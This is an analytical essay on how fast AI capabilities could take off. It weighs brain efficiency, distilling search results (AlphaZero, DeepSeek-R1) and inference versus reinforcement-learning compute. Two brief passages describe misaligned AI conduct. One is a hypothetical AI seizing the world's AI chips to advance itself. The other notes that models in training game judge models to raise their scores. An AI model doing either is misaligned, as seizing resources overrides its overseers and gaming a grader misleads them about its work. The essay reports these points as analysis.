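It has weaknesses, though. Chimpanzees had the same six or seven million years and did not build cities, so time and selection were not enough by themselves. The selection effect also applies here, since only a species that made it through this last stretch can study it. And intelligence may not be what changed most. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the brain as a computer, argues that a human brain is an ordinary primate brain, somewhat larger and with a longer training period. He thinks the big change was language, which let people pass on what they learned instead of losing it when they died, and that this can only happen once. If he is right, human history shows the value of accumulated knowledge, which AI systems trained on human writing already have, but we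 can learn little from it about the returns to a better brain.

### A short program nobody has found

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, less than many video games. Baum argues that this program took so much search to find because it is so compact, while Steven Byrnes argues that its compactness means there can't be much to find.

Byrnes bases his argument in *Foom & Doom 1* largely on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, which start with random connections and all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The same design handles both vision and language. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core"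 and that language models lack it.

A simple program won't necessarily be found soon, because even a short program, like a short cipher key, can take a very long search to find. Cotra considered a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and she doubted that researchers could design one quickly. It would do millions of operations per adjustable number, compared with roughly one to a hundred in an ordinary network. If such designs were easy to find, a model that learned new video games as fast as a person would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, but nobody had one.

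Byrnes replies that valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, and that a problem nobody has solved can still have a simple solution. His examples include wheels on suitcases and causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Byrnes relies on the cortex for evidence that a simple idea is also hidden here.

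He fully defends the simple core and the claim that little research separates the first impressive result from superintelligence, although his range of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess. He also claims that training from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022, but writes "I won't defend that here" and refers readers to another post.

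The hardware figures are at least consistent with one another. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten high-end chips running at 10^15 FLOP per second each would take 23 days to do that much, which is close to the "couple weeks" that Byrnes expects. Spread over a human lifetime of 10^9 seconds, the same compute comes to 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. So Byrnes could be right even if AI is no more efficient than a brain, but the brain's compute would have to be near the low end of the estimates, and researchers would have to use insight to find what evolution found by trial and error.

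The learning would also have to run about 800 times faster than it does in people to fit 32 years of learning into two weeks. Faster chips could provide some of that speedup, but some would have to come from learning many things in parallel. A discussion of *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* raises the possibility that ten copies of a model could each spend an hour learning about something different, such as trucks or baking, and then merge into one model that had learned everything. Brains can't do this, and it is unknown whether a brain-like algorithm could.

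In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader accepted that a new kind of AI might appear but expected a slower takeoff. The reader thought modern language models also have a simple core, one that would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took years of work. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime. It would therefore appear first on a large cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reader also estimated, from results in the board game Go, that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

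Whether a factor of 300 in computing power matters depends on how much the first human-level AI needs for training. If it trains on one graphics card, its developer can rent 300 of them the same day. If it already fills the largest data centre in the world, the developer has to wait for the available computing power to double about eight times.

### Is there much waste left in the brain?

The arguments above assume that AI could match the brain with modest resources and then beat it. Cannell (2023) argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that there is little room to beat it, because the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, where improving it in one respect, such as energy use, would make it worse in another, such as size or speed.

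Cannell is answering Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. He assumes the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, which is about 600,000 electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy) per operation. A millionfold saving would leave less than one electronvolt per operation. Erasing a single bit at body temperature takes at least 0.02 electronvolts, and a synaptic operation has to read a stored value, multiply by it and write back the result, all with few errors. Cannell thinks a saving on that scale would need reversible computers, which avoid erasing information but would probably be enormous or very slow.

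This seems reasonable as an argument about hardware, but it doesn't settle much about search, because energy per operation differs from the number of operations an ability takes. A brain could use almost no energy on each operation and still run an algorithm that takes more operations than necessary.

Cannell infers from convergence that algorithms far better than the brain's would have to be both rare and very hard to find. Evolution tried out circuits for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distant lineages, and AI researchers have since arrived at them again with neural networks. But Shulman's point about the flatworm applies here, because the lineages all inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor and AI researchers took the idea of neural networks from brains. Evolution could also only try designs that grow from a single cell and keep an animal alive at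 every stage, and chips don't have those constraints.

Another reader objected that the same reasoning, applied to apes, would have ruled out humans. Cannell replied that the arrival of language was a one-off event. Someone else asked how Einstein could achieve so much more than an average scientist without any extra computation, and why software couldn't go further in the same direction. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that out of 100 billion people nobody seems to have been ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. That may be true, but people are all small variations on one design, so the best of them can't show how good a different design could be.

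Cannell estimates that training human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. In 2023 he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, enough for about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a week. Suppose each level above human-level AI takes ten times more compute than the one before. An AI that seized all of those chips for a week could then advance not quite one level if human-level AI takes 10^26 FLOP, or about three levels if it takes 10^24.

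This is a good argument against a takeoff that lasts days, but a weaker one against a takeoff that lasts a year. Cannell himself thinks software could improve by "perhaps a few" factors of ten, though he expects much of that to go into reaching human level. One reader who shared his doubts about sudden jumps still expected a hundredfold gain within 6 to 12 months once AI was improving AI. If computing power doubles every year, new chips would take more than six years to provide the same gain.

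### Cheap to run, unknown to find

The brain shows that general intelligence can run on about as much power as a light bulb, and probably on about 10^15 FLOP per second. With the right software, the chips that Cannell counted in 2023 could have run several hundred thousand copies of such an intelligence.

Evolution and the brain can't settle how much computation it would take to find the software for human-level intelligence. Evolution, the only search known to have succeeded, used something like 10^41 FLOP, had no aim, and may have been lucky. Researchers have gradients, neuroscience and much of what people have written, so their search should take much less computation, but nobody has a sound way to calculate how much less. It could take anything from one good idea and a graphics card to more computation than the world will have this century.

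## Can the results of search be learned, so that the search need not be repeated?

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the design of the brain, but children inherit that design without repeating the search. Similarly, AI developers can train a neural network on the results of a program's search, then use the network to replace the search or guide the next one. If this works well enough, much of the heavy computation in present systems needs to be done only once. That would weaken the premise that no method can greatly reduce the computation search requires.

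The best measurements come from board game experiments from 2017 to 2024. Games let researchers count the computation used in a search and measure how much of the benefit a network keeps, though these experiments are too old to show what AI can do now.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle that works like this:

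1. A network looks at a position and gives a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first both are worthless.
2. A tree search plays out many imagined continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, which is usually better than the network's own first choice. It plays both sides until the game ends.
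4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its estimate comes closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the probability after the search. Suppose the network gives a move 10% and the search raises it to 60%. Training then moves the network's 10% towards 60%. The next search in a similar position considers that move early and can use its computation to examine what comes after it.

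AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program of the time, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The difference in computation was smaller than these figures suggest, because AlphaZero's large network needed far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's scoring formula. Still, AlphaZero is a good example of guided search, and it learned the guidance from its own earlier searches.

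Most of the computation went into those searches. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to play the training games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that for two smaller games, too, training the network took much less computation than playing the training games.

### Expert and apprentice

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and called it expert iteration. A tree search acts as a slow expert, and a network acts as a fast apprentice that learns to imitate it. As the apprentice gets better, it guides the search better, which improves the expert.

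The researchers tested each half of the cycle on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Their expert ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. After learning from 400,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When the researchers then used the apprentice to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the original expert. Running the apprentice halved the search's speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search would have raised its win rate against the original expert only to 56%.

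*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search finds a strong move in one position but learns nothing that carries over to other positions. A network can apply what it learned to positions it was not trained on.

In 2017 Paul Christiano proposed a similar cycle, now known as iterated distillation and amplification, as a way to build safe AI. Amplification means improving a model's performance by giving it more computation, for instance by running it many times within a search. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger or slower one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) uses AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, to show how far the cycle can go. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, with a round of distillation every 25,000, or about 196 rounds. After 36 hours it was better than the program that had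 beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its progress levelled off after 40 days, when the network could no longer get much better at predicting what the search would add.

By then the network's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is roughly that of a human professional. A player rated 400 Elo points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Taken literally, the difference means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against itself with search. Elo is not reliable over such a wide gap, but the network clearly hadn't learned everything the search could do.

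### Chess at a glance

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to teach a network as much as possible of what a search finds. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had a modern version of Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the evaluations.

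The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done so by memory alone, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in its training data.

Against other programs it did less well. The researchers also ran a tournament that included two programs with and without their usual search:

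| Player | Elo of the network alone | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, a later program of the same kind | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

In each row, search adds between 410 and 480 points, which means the network alone would score 6% to 9% against the same network with search. But Leela's network alone is almost as strong as AlphaZero with search. A better network can therefore do without search roughly what an older one needed search to do, and adding search improves the better network by about as much as it improved the older one. Amortisation seems to raise the level at which search starts without making search useless. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs that differ in design and training, so the pattern is only suggestive.

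The network received only the current position and had no memory of its plans. When several moves all looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five were all nearly certain to win, so the system still needed a little search.

Whether amortisation saves computation depends on how often the network gets used. If the original search and the learning cost T, a fresh search costs s per case and the network's quick answer costs f, amortisation pays off after

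n = T ÷ (s − f) cases.

Stockfish took about 1,525 milliseconds to judge all the moves in a position, and the network took 57. The network would therefore have to choose about 520 million moves to save the 24 years Stockfish spent on the judgements, not counting the network's training. That is about as many positions as the network learned from.

This calculation makes the network look better than it should, because Stockfish was searching wastefully. It had to spend 50 milliseconds on every move, even hopeless ones. When it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, its rating rose from 2,711 to 2,935. Ruoss and colleagues also say that their network is too slow to do well in computer tournaments with limits on computation. Their experiment is good evidence that a network can learn most of what a search finds, but not that doing so always saves computation.

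*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured more directly how much search extra training can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex on boards of different sizes, then varied how much they searched during play. With ten times the training compute, a network could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search at each move, until there was no search left to remove. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at run time than in training. Run-time compute seems more efficient because it improves only the current move, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Replacing search with training therefore saves compute overall for a player that will make millions of moves, but not for someone who only wants to solve one position.

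Learning did not change how quickly the problem got harder. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed to learn perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 one. Jones also found that a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number won. This is what one would expect if learning to play Hex were largely a matter of trying many strategies and keeping the best, though Jones says it could be a coincidence.

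### From games to language models

A language model can search by writing out several attempts at a problem, as long as something can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way and described the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final answer was right. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

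A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 scores,

where r is the score of that attempt. An attempt that did better than the others became likelier, and one that did worse became less likely. Training covered 32 questions at a time for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

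In one sense the model had learned the results of search, because it usually needed only one attempt to answer a question correctly, where before it had needed about six on average. But its attempts grew much longer during training, as it learned to check its work and try alternatives before answering, so some of the search now happened within each attempt instead of across several. Repeated attempts still helped, since taking the most common answer from several raised accuracy to 86.7%.

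DeepSeek then had an intermediate version of the model generate many answers, kept the best, and used them for further training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, this produced about 800,000 examples, including some unrelated to reasoning. The procedure closely resembles expert iteration, but it uses repeated attempts and a filter instead of tree search.

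The same kind of data also improved much smaller models. DeepSeek found that small models trained on R1's answers, a method called distillation, did better than small models that went through reinforcement learning themselves. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of the distilled models beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini at mathematics and coding. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that small models trained with reinforcement learning "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". This makes sense if small models seldom find good solutions themselves but can learn from the ones they are shown.

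The distilled models are cheaper to run because they are smaller, but they still reason at length because the answers they learned from contained long reasoning. Ord considers a method that would be closer to playing chess at a glance. A developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the final answer directly, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. Ord says it is "not at all clear" whether this would work. The gains might soon run out, each round might take too long, or each new model might have to be much larger than the last to learn what the reasoning adds.

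### New abilities or better odds?

The answer depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about this with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. (For coding and images, they started from models with some extra training.) They gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

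The models that had gone through reinforcement learning did better than the base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could solve.

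Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning for 25 hard problems that a base model had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it then, makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a small model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was allowed, presumably because it had learned new methods from R1.

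Raising a model's success rate still saves a lot of search. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. It will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so by this test it can already solve the problem. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the average number of attempts needed falls thirtyfold, from 50 to fewer than two, and the user no longer has to find the one right answer among dozens of wrong ones. The finding matters more for how far a model can improve by itself. If training only makes existing solutions likelier, a model can't keep improving from round to round as AlphaZero did, and further progress requires a better base model or a better teacher.

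*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) explains why a model might get stuck. When all its attempts at a problem fail, they get the same score, so every advantage in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. AlphaZero doesn't have this difficulty, because it plays against itself, so one side can win however badly both play, and because its tree search suggests improvements in every position.

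Their remedy was a small amount of teaching. They identified the problems a model could barely solve in 256 attempts and those just out of its reach, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to ten of each, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models of seven or eight billion parameters. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because a teacher supplied the new methods, this result supports Yue and colleagues' account of where such methods come from. But it also suggests that a model needs very little outside help to get past its limit.

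Other replies are more favourable to reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues mention research that found an improvement when graders checked the reasoning as well as the answer. They also mention a study in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what a model could solve. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models with the methods of early 2025, and left open whether much more training would change the result. When they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better, but the base model still overtook it.

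The disagreement may be largely about how much search goes into training. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, it needs a million attempts on average to find the first solution. Training can then start to make the solution more likely. No user would make a million attempts, so in practice the model would have gained a new ability. But the number of attempts needed to gain it rises tenfold each time the chance of success falls tenfold, unless a teacher or a better search method helps the model find its first solutions.

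### What learning can't save

Someone still has to supply the computing power for the first search before its results can be distilled. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained by their method is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. Distillation therefore helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. This limits how much it can shorten a takeoff, which consists of reaching abilities that no existing system has.

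What a network learns may also be useless on unfamiliar problems. DeepMind mastered chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, but had to train a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well. Language models learn many subjects at once and can apply much more of what they learn to new problems, so the evidence from games probably overstates this weakness.

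Some problems, such as guessing random passwords, are new every time. Research falls between passwords and chess, because each discovery is new by definition but the methods that lead to it often work again.

Learning from search also requires a reliable way to tell good results from bad. DeepSeek could check mathematics and code automatically, but for tasks such as writing it would have needed another model as the judge, and a model in training tends to find ways to raise its score from the judge without doing better work. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek relied on examples made by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Checking was even easier for AlphaZero, since the rules of a game determine who has won with almost no computation. If checking each attempt required a laboratory experiment, a model could not make five million attempts.

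### One discovery, many copies

Anyone with the file can copy a trained network in minutes, whereas a chess grandmaster can't hand over twenty years of practice to a beginner. If a million copies of Ruoss and colleagues' network were running, the 24 years of Stockfish's work would come to about 13 minutes per copy.

When the result of a search can be learned and reused, it is reasonable to put far more computation into the search than any single use could justify. Ord gives rough figures for a language model about the size of GPT-4. It learns from 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes about 1,000 in a typical answer. After about ten billion questions, answering has used more computation than the main stage of training did. If each answer took 100,000 tokens of reasoning, this would take only 100 million questions. A company that expects that many questions has a strong reason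 to run a large search once and train the result into the model.

Whether the results of search can be learned also affects how much the first human-level AI could do as soon as it was ready. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. Ord points out that if the model reached human level only by using 100 times as much computation on every task, the same chips could run just 1% as many. If they could otherwise have run a million copies, they would now run 10,000. If the developer could then distil the long reasoning into answers that took a hundredth of the computation, the same chips could run a million copies.

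## How much does longer thinking buy, and what does it cost?

A model has to do long reasoning before a developer can distil it into short answers. How much the compute needed for that reasoning delays the first human-level AI depends on how much extra thinking improves a model's ability, and on whether better training can replace that thinking.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A developer can use more inference compute by letting a model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by running the model many times on the same problem and checking the results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats searches over partial solutions, such as beam search, as a separate method, and notes that the methods differ in how much compute they need and how they fail. A budget of a million tokens therefore means little without specifying how the system uses it.

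A long chain of reasoning can build on partial results. Suppose a proof has five steps and a model gets each step right one time in ten. If it can tell immediately whether a step works, it needs about 50 tries at single steps. If it learns only whether the whole proof is right, it needs to write 100,000 proofs on average. The earlier cash machine example showed the same difference between having each digit confirmed and having only the full code confirmed.

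The advantage of longer thinking disappears if the model can't spot its own mistakes, because it may build on an early error when it would do better to start again. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) reviews research with mixed results. Long chains can beat many short ones on problems that researchers constructed for the purpose, but in other experiments continued reasoning stopped helping or made the answers worse.

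### The price of a lucky attempt

The cost of repeated attempts is easier to work out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n attempts fail. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success, and 200 give an 87% chance. If p is one in a million, it takes about 700,000 attempts to reach a 50% chance.

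| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 99% |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,300 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 2.3 million | 0.1% |

A right answer is useful only if someone can identify it, so the last column assumes a fairly good checker, which accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer in a thousand. This checker is good enough when p is 10%. When p is one in a million, it accepts about a thousand wrong answers for every right one, and a longer search doesn't improve that ratio. The checker's error rate has to be well below p. DeepSeek avoided this problem by taking the most common answer, but that works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely on a problem the model almost never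 solves.

Better guidance and more attempts can replace each other. On long problems the gain from guidance multiplies at each step, as it did for the planner choosing six moves. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so it needs over 700,000 attempts for a better than even chance of solving the problem. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it gets all 20 right 12% of the time and needs only six attempts. But somebody with the weaker model, a perfect checker and enough chips could solve the problem without waiting for better training.

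The formula applies to one problem at a time, and p varies a lot between problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was right 68.7% of the time on a single attempt. If it had that chance on every question, four attempts would have produced at least one right answer 99% of the time. The actual figure was 83.6%, because the model got some questions wrong nearly every time, and repeating those doesn't help.

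### Ord's exchange rate

Whether a developer should spend more on training or on thinking depends on how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. The best-known estimate comes from Toby Ord, who derived it from two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One chart shows the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with the compute used to answer. Both plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplies compute by the same factor.

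Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads them like this. A hundred times more inference took the score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning took it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten to produce the same gain, and matching 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. (Taken literally, the scores he reads off give a factor nearer 4,000, which is a fair indication of how rough the estimate is.)

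Ord checked the rate against later models. In a chart for o3, o1's successor, the score on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This matches Ord's rate, since the square root of ten is about three. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. This also fits if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but that figure is a guess.

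Reinforcement learning was still good value, because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. This gave users the equivalent of three times as many reasoning tokens on every question. But reinforcement learning stops being such good value once it costs as much as pre-training, and a chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 model reached that point in July 2025. From there, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5, and later ones by nearly ten.

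Ord then estimates what it would take to repeat the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pre-training. He treats that as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference, although Jones's results in Hex suggest a figure closer to 200. He then squares the 1,000 to estimate that reinforcement learning would have to increase a millionfold. To achieve that starting from Grok 4, a developer would have to replace each of 200,000 chips with five new data centres. He concluded in November 2025 that reinforcement learning might keep producing gains with little compute for another jump or two, and that most later progress would require more thinking per question.

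### How much of the gain was thinking?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also tried to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models came from longer thinking. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was developed from. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths, then looked at how far below that line the earlier model scored at its own usual length. He attributes that gap to training and the rest of the improvement to longer thinking.

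| Test | Gain from training, in percentage points | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition papers) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Two researchers at Epoch AI, using the same data, had estimated that training and longer thinking each accounted for about half of the gain. They had attributed all of the reasoning model's improvement with thinking turned off to training, but in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the earlier model.

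Ord's method is better, but the split shouldn't be relied on too heavily. It covers one pair of models from one company, and the earlier model needed the training to make good use of 30 times as many tokens. If neither the training nor the tokens would have produced the 45 points alone, there is no single correct way to divide the points between them. The table does show that even after the training is paid for, a user has to pay for the tokens on every question.

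### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning yields small gains for a lot of compute. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes an explanation based on how much information a model receives.

In pre-training, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but by late in training the model can predict most of the text, so the correct token provides only about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model may write 10,000 tokens before getting feedback on whether the answer was right. That feedback is at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, an attempt might run to a million tokens, which reduces the information per token by another factor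 of 100.

A pass/fail result gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt, and only on problems it solves half the time. If it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, because failure is expected. At one success in a million, an attempt yields about 0.00002 bits. So a model learns the least per attempt from the hardest problems, where it most needs to learn.

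Low information doesn't fully explain Ord's slope, though. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative, its curve would be shifted along the compute axis but rise just as steeply. The slope changes only if the information gap grows during training. It probably does, because attempts get longer as the model learns to reason, as they did for DeepSeek. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Where the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope, which is about what Ord observed. If so, developers could make the curve steeper by keeping attempts short.

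Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that developers can provide more than one bit by scoring partial success, and that a bit about whether a solution worked is far more valuable than a bit about the wording of a hasty forum comment. He suspects that the shortage of information makes the gains from reinforcement learning narrow. Pre-training taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, while reinforcement learning improves the skills that developers select, so each new skill may need its own expensive search.

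### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this. If a model can solve a task at all, extra inference often seems to be the more efficient way to improve its results. Epoch AI even suspects that Ord underrates inference, because he mostly leaves out methods such as best-of-N. It also agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. But earlier models couldn't do some of those tasks with any amount of inference, so Ord's exchange rate is meaningless for them.

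Epoch AI objects that the 10,000-fold figure comes from a few data points on charts whose axes had no numbers. The missing numbers are the weaker part of the objection, since Ord also reproduces a later version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms that both charts cover a factor of 100 in compute. The scarcity of data is a real problem, because Ord's evidence comes almost entirely from one company, and he says that developers treat training curves as confidential.

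Better methods are a bigger problem for his estimate. Epoch AI cites a study in which one way of doing reinforcement learning produced more than twice the slope of another on similar tests, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Because the axis is logarithmic, doubling the slope would shrink the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold and make reinforcement learning as good as inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the bill. The rate probably describes the methods of 2024 and 2025 reasonably well, but there is very little evidence that it is a permanent fact about learning.

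Epoch AI also argues that the price of any particular ability soon falls. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of nearly nine in eight months, but the cost fell by a factor of only about three, because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive. This is another example of amortisation, since some of the search had evidently moved out of the answer and into the model.

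Epoch AI warns that cheap models do best on this kind of test and seem more brittle elsewhere, so benchmarks may exaggerate the saving.

Ord is mostly describing customers who want the strongest AI available and have to pay for long thinking each time a new ability appears. Epoch AI is mostly describing customers who can wait a year and get the same ability for much less. A takeoff consists of new abilities, so Ord's customers matter more for its first steps. But cheap access to last year's abilities frees chips for the next attempt. For example, a model that arrived eight months later could do without about 38 million of the 43 million tokens.

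### Proofs as evidence about search

In 2026, AI systems began to prove famous open conjectures. These proofs are much better evidence of what large amounts of thinking can do than school competition results were.

In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. The agents proved that they can. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents had their answer about 88 hours after the first of them started. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. The company used 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about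 100 years.

OpenAI also had a hint that the problem was within reach, which is a form of guidance. It started the run after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and two mathematicians had in fact spent almost a year on related work, with a lot of help from AI.

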